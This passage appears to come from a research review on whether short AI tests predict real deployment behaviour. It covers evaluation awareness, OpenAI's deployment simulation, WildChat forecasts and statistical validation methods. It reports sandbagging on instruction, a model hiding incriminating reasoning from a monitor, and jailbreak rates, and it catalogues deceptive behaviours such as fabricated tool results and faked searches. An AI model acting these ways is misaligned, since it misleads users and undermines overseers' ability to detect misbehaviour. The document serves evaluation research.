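The detector relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Similar features caused its false alarms, many of which came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. When GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to real conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

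The table also shows that the first two abilities can differ widely. In one group of evaluations, the model reasoned about oversight in fewer than 1% of cases, although the detector recognised nearly every transcript as a test. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested unprompted, or may not write it down if it does.

There is less evidence about changes in behaviour. Williams and colleagues report that reasoning about tests and oversight seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the new replies to real conversations. This finding is a judgement about transcripts, not a comparison of how the model acts when it believes it is being tested and when it doesn't.

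Nguyen and colleagues came closer to such a comparison with Llama 3.3 70B. They found a direction in its activations that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.816, whereas prompt length gave only 0.584. When they told the model to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing the activations along the direction recovered less than 5% of the loss. Adding a line about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%, which puts accuracy at about 51%. So the model had an internal signal that distinguished tests from real use, but changing it barely affected this behaviour. The result may not apply to a model that underperforms on purpose without being told to.

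The signal may reflect a prompt's layout rather than testing itself. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that classifiers of this kind mainly pick up the layout of benchmarks and fail on freely written prompts. Better training data may help, since Devbunova recovered a genuine signal by training on pairs that separated format from context, according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) likewise used 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. If models respond only to layout, testers can solve much of the problem by making test prompts look like ordinary messages.

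Williams and colleagues did not test near-empty prompts, so the 98.9% figure may not apply to a prompt such as "Actually,". That prompt has none of the exam-like features that made the other tests recognizable, but few users open a conversation with it, so a detector might well flag it as a test.

### When leaving out the context is right

Some questions are about a model's default behavior, before an operator or user has influenced it. A developer who wants to know whether a new round of training made a model more sycophantic has to exclude other influences. Studies of context need this baseline too. Jain and colleagues could attribute a 45-point rise to Gemini's memory profiles only because they had also tested Gemini without any context.

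Much real use also involves little context. Jain and colleagues point out that conversations in WildChat average only 2.5 turns, so few would reach the fifteenth turn of Lu and colleagues' simulations. But WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and agents now work very differently. A single agentic task can involve hundreds of tool calls, according to Williams and colleagues.

Some behaviours hardly change when the context does. The models that Lu and colleagues tested kept their usual character through whole conversations about code, and those that Li and colleagues tested performed almost as well when they had to write summaries from split instructions. A few models' stated honesty matched their behaviour across separate conversations. But a short test can't identify these stable cases by itself. Of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested, only GPT 5.1 didn't clearly become more sycophantic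 with either the students' chats or their memory profiles, yet its score without context, 41%, was in the middle of the group.

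## How well can deployment behaviour be forecast before release?

Logs of real conversations contain the earlier turns and the users' purposes that a short test leaves out. A developer with these logs can give an unreleased model real messages instead of invented ones and count how often it misbehaves, as a forecast of its behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-5 series, then compared their forecasts with what the models did in ChatGPT after release.

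### How the method works

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The researchers sample user messages at random from the logs of a model already in use. For each one, they keep the conversation prefix (everything up to and including that message) and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix, which is called resampling.
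3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. A grader, in this case another model, labels the new replies. The share it flags for a given misbehaviour is the forecast. The researchers then freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions.
5. After release, the same grader labels replies from real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

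The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others.

The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a search or claiming to have finished a task. All of them are rare, with rates in GPT-5.4's real conversations ranging from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

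The simulation produces only one new reply per conversation, and any earlier replies in the prefix come from the older model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. The forecast also predicts only what the grader will flag. A grader that misses half of all harassing replies will probably miss about half both before and after release, so a forecast can look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low.

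### Predicting rises and falls

A developer about to replace a model may mainly want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for this purpose, which are real conversations selected because earlier models had responded badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. For example, GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the difficult harassment prompts, but the grader flagged only 0.06% of its real replies for harassment.

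The difficult prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons across the three changes of model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In 13 of these, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). For changes this large across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the gap was narrower, with the simulation right in 20 (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16 (59%).

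Part of the gap comes from content that supports extremism. No model failed on any of the difficult prompts in this category, so the prompts predicted no change in all three cases where there was a large one, which counted as wrong. For the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. The two methods gave different predictions for only two of these ten, both about help with violent crime, and the simulation was right each time.

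A test whose score stays at zero cannot predict changes, so it is fair to count the extremism cases against the difficult prompts. But extremist content is so rare that GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000 comes from about two replies. The evidence favours the simulation, but it is much weaker than the gap between 92% and 54% makes it look.

### How close were the forecast rates?

Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast and real rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across the 60 pairs, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. On this scale, going from 2 to 20 per 100,000 counts as much as going from 20 to 200, so the most common misbehaviours don't dominate the result.

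A correlation this high is weak evidence that the method can forecast change, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For instance, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both concealed uncertainty in about 245 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe help with self-harm in about 4 or 5. Any forecast that gets these large differences roughly right will have a high correlation, even if it is wrong about every change.

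In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a log-scale correlation of 0.88 with the model's real rates, only slightly higher than the 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates without any simulation.

This makes the old rates an important baseline. Anyone who has already measured the current model can predict, without further testing, that the next one will behave the same way. The table shows how the simulation compared with this assumption for eight kinds of misbehaviour, in cases per 100,000 replies.

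| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
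| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation forecast some of these very well. It correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, which made the forecast 21 times too low.

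OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change also gives a median error of about 1.5, and its largest error is a factor of about 5, for extremism.

### The test against unchanged rates

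Before looking at GPT-5.4's real rates, Williams and colleagues registered the prediction that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast with a standard measure of how surprising the outcome is. For a forecast rate p and a real rate q, the score is

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

and a lower loss is better. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66), so the prediction failed.

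This measure gives much more weight to common misbehaviour. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts and 3.5 for extremism, but the error on fabricated facts added about 40 times as much to the loss. The overall result depends heavily on a few categories. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had a lower average loss than assuming no change. The test therefore doesn't show that the simulation is worse, but there is no good evidence yet that it is better.

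Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed more. It had a smaller error than an assumption of no change for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a developer, but this comparison favours the simulation because it selects cases where an assumption of no change must be off by at least that factor. Nobody knows before release which cases those will be.

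Williams and colleagues registered one set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they found and corrected two mistakes in the baseline figures. The table shows the p-values for the claim that the simulation is better than each baseline.

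| Forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, real rates still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrected baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either baseline. The original analysis contained mistakes, including a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7 and made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they say the final result against the difficult prompts should not count as confirmation.

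This test also put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage. The researchers had to fit a line for each category to turn a failure rate such as 21% into a forecast for real use, and each line was based on data from only three earlier models.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies to prefixes from its own real conversations as well as to GPT-5.2's prefixes. Differences between its new and real replies to its own prefixes come mainly from the simulated environment, and differences between its new replies to the two sets of prefixes come from the change in conversations.

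The two errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rate on own prefixes) × (rate on own prefixes / real rate)

Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, the simulated rate on the model's own prefixes is 10, and the forecast from the older prefixes is 5. The environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 3, and the older prefixes lower it by a further factor of 2, so the total error is a factor of 6. If the forecast were 20, the errors would partly cancel, and the total error would be a factor of 1.5.

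For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real product, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because a developer can improve a simulation more easily than it can predict what users will do. The shift in conversations was small here partly because the models were closely related and released a few months apart. A major new feature could change how people use a model much more.

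OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another way to reduce the error. OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out. This would have improved the harassment forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulated rate fell only slightly, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56 gives a forecast of about 54, much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92 to about 81 when the real rate was 110.

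When OpenAI later simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error from the environment fell to a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against the real rates, because the simulation had changed too much since it made them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer disallowed responses on mental health.

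### Finding misbehaviour nobody was looking for

A fixed set of test prompts can only measure what its designers thought of. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that model, they found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release. This is one fairly common case, found in hindsight, so it doesn't show how often the audit would miss a behaviour. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour.

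The simulation could reveal that calculator hacking existed, but its forecast of the rate in GPT-5.4 was badly wrong. The simulation is also unlikely to find very rare failures. OpenAI says it could not measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages in these experiments, and it still uses adversarial tests for rare and severe risks.

### Agents and their tools

Replaying logs is harder with agents, because a new model may run a command that the old one never ran, and the log won't contain its result. Letting an unreleased model run the command on a live system could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

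Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, make up the results. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had access to a record of what had happened in the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and results, and network services it could read but not change.

To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra information, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all the extra information, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell them apart. A stronger judge might still detect a difference, and the researchers had adjusted the simulator's instructions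 over several rounds to fool this one. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, though, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

OpenAI has since used the method on a newer agent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. The grader judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and in other tests in the same document, Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore be because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect. OpenAI also warns that employees' tasks differ from those of outside users.

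### Forecasts from old public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent logs. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

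Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the deception-related misbehaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two members of the team, compared five models in a further analysis, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, but this partly reflects the fact that some misbehaviours are more common than others. Ranking the models separately for each kind of misbehaviour removes that effect, and the average rank correlation between WildChat and real use was then 0.57. This is fairly good evidence that old conversations can help to distinguish between related models.

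Forecasts based on WildChat were much less accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as misstating tool results and falsely claiming to work in the background. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat's users had a plain chat assistant, so their conversations rarely lead a new model to do long tasks with tools.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating difficult test conversations, and for these the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. That is high for such different tests, but neither ranking comes from deployment. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may reflect general quality, such as how often a model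 makes things up. Scores on both tests also improved over the period in which the models were released, which alone would make the rankings similar.

### Simulated customers at a bank

Some companies invent long, detailed test conversations. The Brazilian digital bank Nubank, for example, tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares these simulations with real conversations for four successive versions of an agent that handles card deliveries.

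A simulator called Snowglobe gives each customer a personality and a goal, replies to the agent, and simulates the results of the agent's tool calls. For comparison, the researchers built a simpler simulator by prompting one model to play the customer and another to play the tools. A model then graded the conversations on five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent had failed to reissue a card properly. The table shows the average failure rates.

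| Agent version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly ranked version 4 best and version 2 worst. It swapped the other two, but its scores for them were almost the same. The correlation between its scores and the real failure rates was 0.74. With only four versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.0, and a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six.

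The simpler simulator was closer to the real rate for versions 1, 2 and 3. But its overall correlation was −0.09, and it rated version 4 as the worst when it was really the best, so a developer who used it to choose a version would have rejected the right one. More elaborate prompts are therefore not enough to make a test predictive, and close agreement on most of the rates can still lead to a bad choice.

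Snowglobe's simulated customers did not behave much like real ones. They typically wrote 111 words per conversation, while real customers wrote 19. Seven experts who read a mix of real and simulated conversations correctly identified 77 out of 100. A simulation can apparently rank versions fairly well without being convincing, at least when the differences between versions are large.

Nubank then used simulations to develop a new agent that handles a wider range of card problems. The company chose the version that made the fewest unnecessary transfers to human staff. In a live experiment, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the old delivery agent. A satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, rose by 36.7 points.

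Alcobaça and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of the new agent, which differed in the underlying model, how much it reasoned and its numerical format. The model they chose failed at looking up information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the existing one, so they revised its instructions before testing it on customers. In the live experiment, the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not clearly change.

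These large improvements show that simulation can be part of a successful development process. They are weaker evidence that the simulations predicted the live results, because Nubank did not try the rejected candidates on customers, and those might have done just as well. The simulations also used made-up tool results, so they could not reveal faults in the bank's own systems.

### What this means for short tests

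Williams and colleagues compared two sets of real conversations that differed mainly in how OpenAI chose them. The simulation used a random sample, while the difficult prompts, which did worse, were a collection of past failures. The comparison is therefore evidence for using representative conversations. It doesn't measure the validity of minimal prompts such as "Actually," or "accountant is", because the study didn't test any set of them.

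A typical short test is also unrepresentative, because its designer picks the prompts, and it lacks the context that even the difficult prompts had. It would probably forecast changes less well than the simulation, but this is a guess, and it could be wrong for behaviours that depend little on context.

Some real messages are nearly empty too. In 3% of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled, the user sent only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll did not report separately how well these greetings predicted behaviour. If greetings do help, they would do so as a small part of a representative sample, with the chat template in place.

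The previous-rate baseline also matters for short tests. Suppose a set of short prompts measures 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the results have a correlation of 0.85 with the rates in deployment. GPT-5.2's rates had a slightly higher correlation with GPT-5.4's. To be useful for forecasting, a short test has to show which rates will change when a new model arrives, or how models differ on the same behaviour.

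## How can a short test be checked against conversation logs?

To check a short test against real use, a researcher needs several models, their scores on the test, and logs of how the same models behaved in conversation. Nobody seems to have published a complete study of this kind for short prompts, but researchers have tried most of the parts separately. The following procedure is a proposal that puts their methods together:

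1. Name the behaviour and the kind of prediction.
2. Write a coding scheme and check the grader against people.
3. Sample the logs uniformly and allow for repeat users.
4. Run the short test and freeze its scores before anyone looks at the logs.
5. Compare the scores with what happened in the logs.
6. Require the test to do better than the previous model's rate.
7. Check that the test predicts its own behaviour better than unrelated ones.
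8. Repeat the study at the next release.

### Defining and grading the behaviour

Following Salaudeen and colleagues, the tester starts from the claim. Caution is a construct, so nobody can count it directly in a log, but people can count needless confirmation, where the model asks for confirmation or clarification instead of completing a clear task. A tester could give a model 300 clear one-line requests, such as "Convert 12 miles to kilometres", and record how often it replies with a question. The near-empty prompt "Actually," would not work here, because asking what the user wants is a sensible reply to it.

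Each kind of prediction needs a different comparison. If the test predicts that a behaviour occurs at all, the tester only has to find one case in the logs. If it predicts a rate, the tester calculates the ratio between the predicted rate and the real one. If it predicts a change, the tester counts how often it gets the direction right. If it predicts how models rank, the tester calculates a correlation across models.

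People should try out the coding scheme before a model does. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had GPT-4o-mini label whether a chatbot had completed the user's task. Two people who labelled a sample by hand agreed on only 62% of it, with a kappa of 0.25, so the question itself was part of the problem. The model agreed with one of them on 52% of the sample and with the other on 39%. The sample contained extra examples of the rarer labels. After weighting it to match the full data, Hicke and Tomlinson estimated agreement at 72% and 81%. In many of the conversations the model labelled incomplete, the user had no concrete task and had perhaps only said "Hi". A grader could easily make the same mistake with near-empty prompts.

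*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) describes a simple preliminary check. The researchers wrote ten prompts with obvious features, such as a long list of specifications, and predicted how the grading model would label them. All four predicted differences appeared. This shows that the labels differ in the expected direction, but not that they are accurate on real messages, so two people also audited 100 replies.

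Rare behaviours need a very accurate grader. Suppose needless confirmation occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 80% of the cases but also wrongly flags 0.05% of the other replies. It will flag 16 real cases and 50 false ones, so the measured rate will be 66, more than three times the true one. In general, if p is the true rate, s the share of cases caught and f the false-alarm rate, the measured rate is q = sp + f(1 − p), which gives

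p = (q − f)/(s − f)

This correction is sensitive to small errors in f. If the tester takes f to be 0.06% instead of 0.05%, the corrected rate drops from 20 to about 7.5. Having people read all 66 flagged replies is safer. Missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among nearly 100,000 unflagged replies, so the tester should also run the grader on a set of known cases to measure how often it misses them.

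Researchers can use a second grader to find out how much the first one misses. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two toxicity detectors on users' messages. One flagged 8.12% of the messages and the other 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When the researchers checked messages that only one detector had flagged, most were toxic.

### Drawing a fair sample

Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from the logs. This gives long conversations more weight than drawing whole conversations does, because long conversations contain more messages. Either method can be right, but the tester has to say whether a rate is per reply or per conversation.

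Conversations from the same person tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than conversations from different people. If a user has m conversations and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent conversations by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

because each conversation brings m − 1 extra correlations with it. WildChat has about five conversations per internet address. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so 10,000 conversations are worth about 7,100 independent ones. The loss is greater if a few users are very active. In a later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that looked like shared networks. These were fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but had produced about a fifth of the conversations.

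One remedy is to use a single conversation per user, but this estimates the rate for a typical user instead of a typical conversation. To keep every conversation, the tester can draw users at random with replacement, include all of each user's conversations, recalculate the result many times and use the spread of the results as the margin of error. Internet addresses identify users only roughly, because people change networks and share them.

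Filtering conversation logs can remove the behaviour that a test is meant to measure. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations that excluded immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit. These exclusions made sense for the paper's purpose, but they would make the sample unsuitable for checking a test of refusals.

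### Freezing the scores and comparing them

The tester should record the exact prompts, settings, model version and grader instructions, along with the test scores, in a dated public registry. The registration should also include the rule that turns a test score into a forecast. For the difficult prompts, Williams and colleagues fitted lines of the form

log(real rate) = α log(test failure rate) + β

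This rule can fail badly when a model passes every test prompt. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 11.4.

The sampling period should also be fixed in advance. Williams and colleagues chose the period from 7 to 21 days after release.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides figures for a small version of the comparison. Its dataset contains a million conversations from a free website where people could try 25 models. Zheng and colleagues picked 50 jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into producing restricted content) from the dataset and ran them on several models. They also counted successful jailbreaks in the logs. The table compares the two results, which the paper did not do, and gives the log figures as a share of all the model's conversations.

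| Model | Success on the 50 jailbreaks | Success in the logs | Logged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B chat | 16% | 0.18% | 29,971 |
| Claude 2 | 18% | 0.80% | 2,241 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 1.24% | 7,578 |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 1.49% | 7,304 |
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2.74% | 490,712 |
| Alpaca 13B | 74% | 3.38% | 62,469 |

The correlation between the test and the logs is 0.99, and apart from one tie, both rank the models in the same order. However, the test's rates are 22 to 90 times higher than those in the logs. The result is encouraging for tests that record behaviour directly, but agreement was easier to get here because the prompts came from the same logs, the same company's moderation tool graded both sides, and the models ranged from some with no safety training to some with a lot. A test made of short invented prompts would lack the first two of these advantages. Some of the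 logs may also come from an earlier version of Vicuna than the one tested.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Even if a short test's results correlate well with the new model's rates, it should predict them better than assuming no change from the old model. For each behaviour, the tester calculates the difference between the short test's error and the error from assuming no change. Williams and colleagues then applied a sign-flip test to these differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the tester flips the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average favours the short test at least as much as the real average does. With k behaviours there are 2^k combinations, so the p-value cannot be below 1/2^k. The minimum is 0.0625 with four behaviours, so a study needs at least five to get below the usual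 0.05 threshold.

The test should also predict the behaviour it is meant to measure better than it predicts other behaviours, which psychologists call discriminant validity. The tester can make a table of correlations with the short tests as rows and the behaviours in the logs as columns. If the test of needless confirmation correlates 0.50 with needless confirmation and 0.55 with fabricated facts, it probably measures general quality. A difference this small will often be due to chance.

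Progress over time can produce a correlation too, because newer models tend to do better on many measures. The partial correlation removes this by comparing what is left of the test score x and the real rate y after subtracting each one's straight-line trend over release date t:

r(xy without t) = (r_xy − r_xt r_yt) / √[(1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²)]

If the test and the real rate correlate 0.60 with each other, and each correlates −0.70 with release date, their partial correlation controlling for release date is (0.60 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or only about 0.22.

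Repeating the study at the next release shows whether the relationship was luck. The relationship may also have stopped holding, for instance because the developer trained the new model on the test prompts, so it is worth keeping some prompts private. The tester also needs to know exactly which model answered. Alexander and Kling (2026) studied economic advice from six models in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, but they could access the two newest only under undated names, so someone who repeats the study later may get a different model under the same name.

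### How many models and conversations are enough?

The number of models limits any claim about ranking. Suppose a study of 12 models finds a correlation of r = 0.5. To get a confidence interval, statisticians convert r with Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

The standard error of r is about (1 − r²)/√n, and the slope of z as a function of r is 1/(1 − r²). Multiplying them gives z a standard error of about 1/√n whatever the correlation is, or 1/√(n − 3) with a correction for small samples. Here z is 0.549 and its standard error is 1/√9, or 0.333, so the 95% interval for z is 0.549 ± 1.96 × 0.333, or −0.104 to 1.203. Converting back gives a range for the correlation of about −0.10 to 0.83, which is too wide to tell whether the test is useless or excellent.

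With 16 models, the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.5 would just exclude zero. A study needs about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, because the Fisher-transformed correlation, 0.549, must be at least 2.8 standard errors from zero. Models from the same developer resemble each other, so 29 models from three companies provide less evidence than 29 independent models. Contreras repeated the analysis of 25 models, leaving out each developer's models in turn, which shows whether the whole result depends on one company.

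For claims about occurrence, the number of replies matters more. If a behaviour has a rate of p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent replies is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no cases solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a test of n = 300 requests finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. A quick approximation is 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. The test therefore can't rule out a failure rate near 1%, or 1,000 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking in ChatGPT was much lower, at 35.2 per 100,000.

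The same equation gives the number of conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, this comes to about 8,500 conversations with one graded reply each. Measuring the rate to within 20% either way at 95% confidence takes about 273,000. With K cases, the standard error is about 1/√K as a share of the count, so this margin requires 1.96/√K = 0.2, or about 96 cases. All these numbers are higher when the logs include correlated conversations from the same users.

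Auditors may also need to see several cases before they recognise a new behaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed they would need ten, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new behaviours that occur in more than roughly 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. If they had needed only one case and had been looking for a single behaviour, the limit would have been about 0.4 per 100,000.

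These formulas assume that every reply comes from a freshly drawn prompt. Ten prompts run 30 times each also make 300 replies, but they cover only ten situations. Running each prompt just once or twice can miss occasional failures, since a prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass even three runs in a row 86% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) explores whether similarities between prompts can show which apparently safe ones deserve more runs.

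### A ladder of conditions

If a short test fails to predict behaviour in the logs, one way to find out why is to add the missing context in stages and run the same models, with the same settings, at every stage. The last two columns show invented results for needless confirmation, with a real rate of 20 per 100,000.

| Condition | What the model receives | Rate per 100,000 | Correlation with real rates |
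|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | The test request alone | 0 | none |
| Chat template | The same request in the model's template | 900 | 0.10 |
| System prompt | The product's instructions, then the request | 700 | 0.15 |
| First user message | The instructions, then a real opening message | 40 | 0.55 |
| Full prefix | The instructions and the real conversation so far | 25 | 0.65 |

In this example, the models respond to the bare prompt by continuing the text instead of asking questions, so they all score zero and the scores can't correlate with anything. The correlation improves most when real opening messages replace the test requests, so the tester should rewrite those requests. Adding conversation history would help much less. If adding the product's system prompt had produced the big improvement instead, the old requests might work well with that prompt. The remaining gap between 25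 and 20 would come from the simulated environment or from chance.

The last step has a precedent. Huang and colleagues had four models write new replies at every round of 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds each, but they compared kinds of conversation history rather than short tests. No study seems to have carried out all the steps.

How much the last stage can matter depends on how long the logged conversations are. In WildChat's first release, about 41% of conversations have more than one round. In the rest, the first message and the full prefix are the same. Publicly shared ChatGPT conversations are longer. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) examines 1,000 user messages from such conversations in 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, and more than half in each year came after the opening message.

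The stages may also interact. A system prompt might have no effect on a one-line request but a large effect on a long conversation, so the real opening messages are worth running without the system prompt too. Outsiders can rarely run every stage, because providers of closed models don't normally let them remove the template, and a product's system prompt may be secret. The ladder also requires many replies when a behaviour is rare. If it occurs in 25 of every 100,000 replies, collecting 100 cases takes about 400,000 replies per model. Testers should probably try the ladder on something common first, such as reply length or the use of disclaimers.

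### Which logs exist, and who can use them?

Outside researchers mostly depend on four public collections.

| Collection | Conversations | Period | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 1.04 million | April 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Free chatbot |
| WildChat-4.8M, public version | 3.2 million | March 2023 to July 2025 | GPT models, including GPT-4o and o1 | Free chatbot |
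| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million | April to August 2023 | 25 models | Free site for trying models |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | April 2023 to October 2025 | Five companies' chatbots | Chats that users shared publicly |

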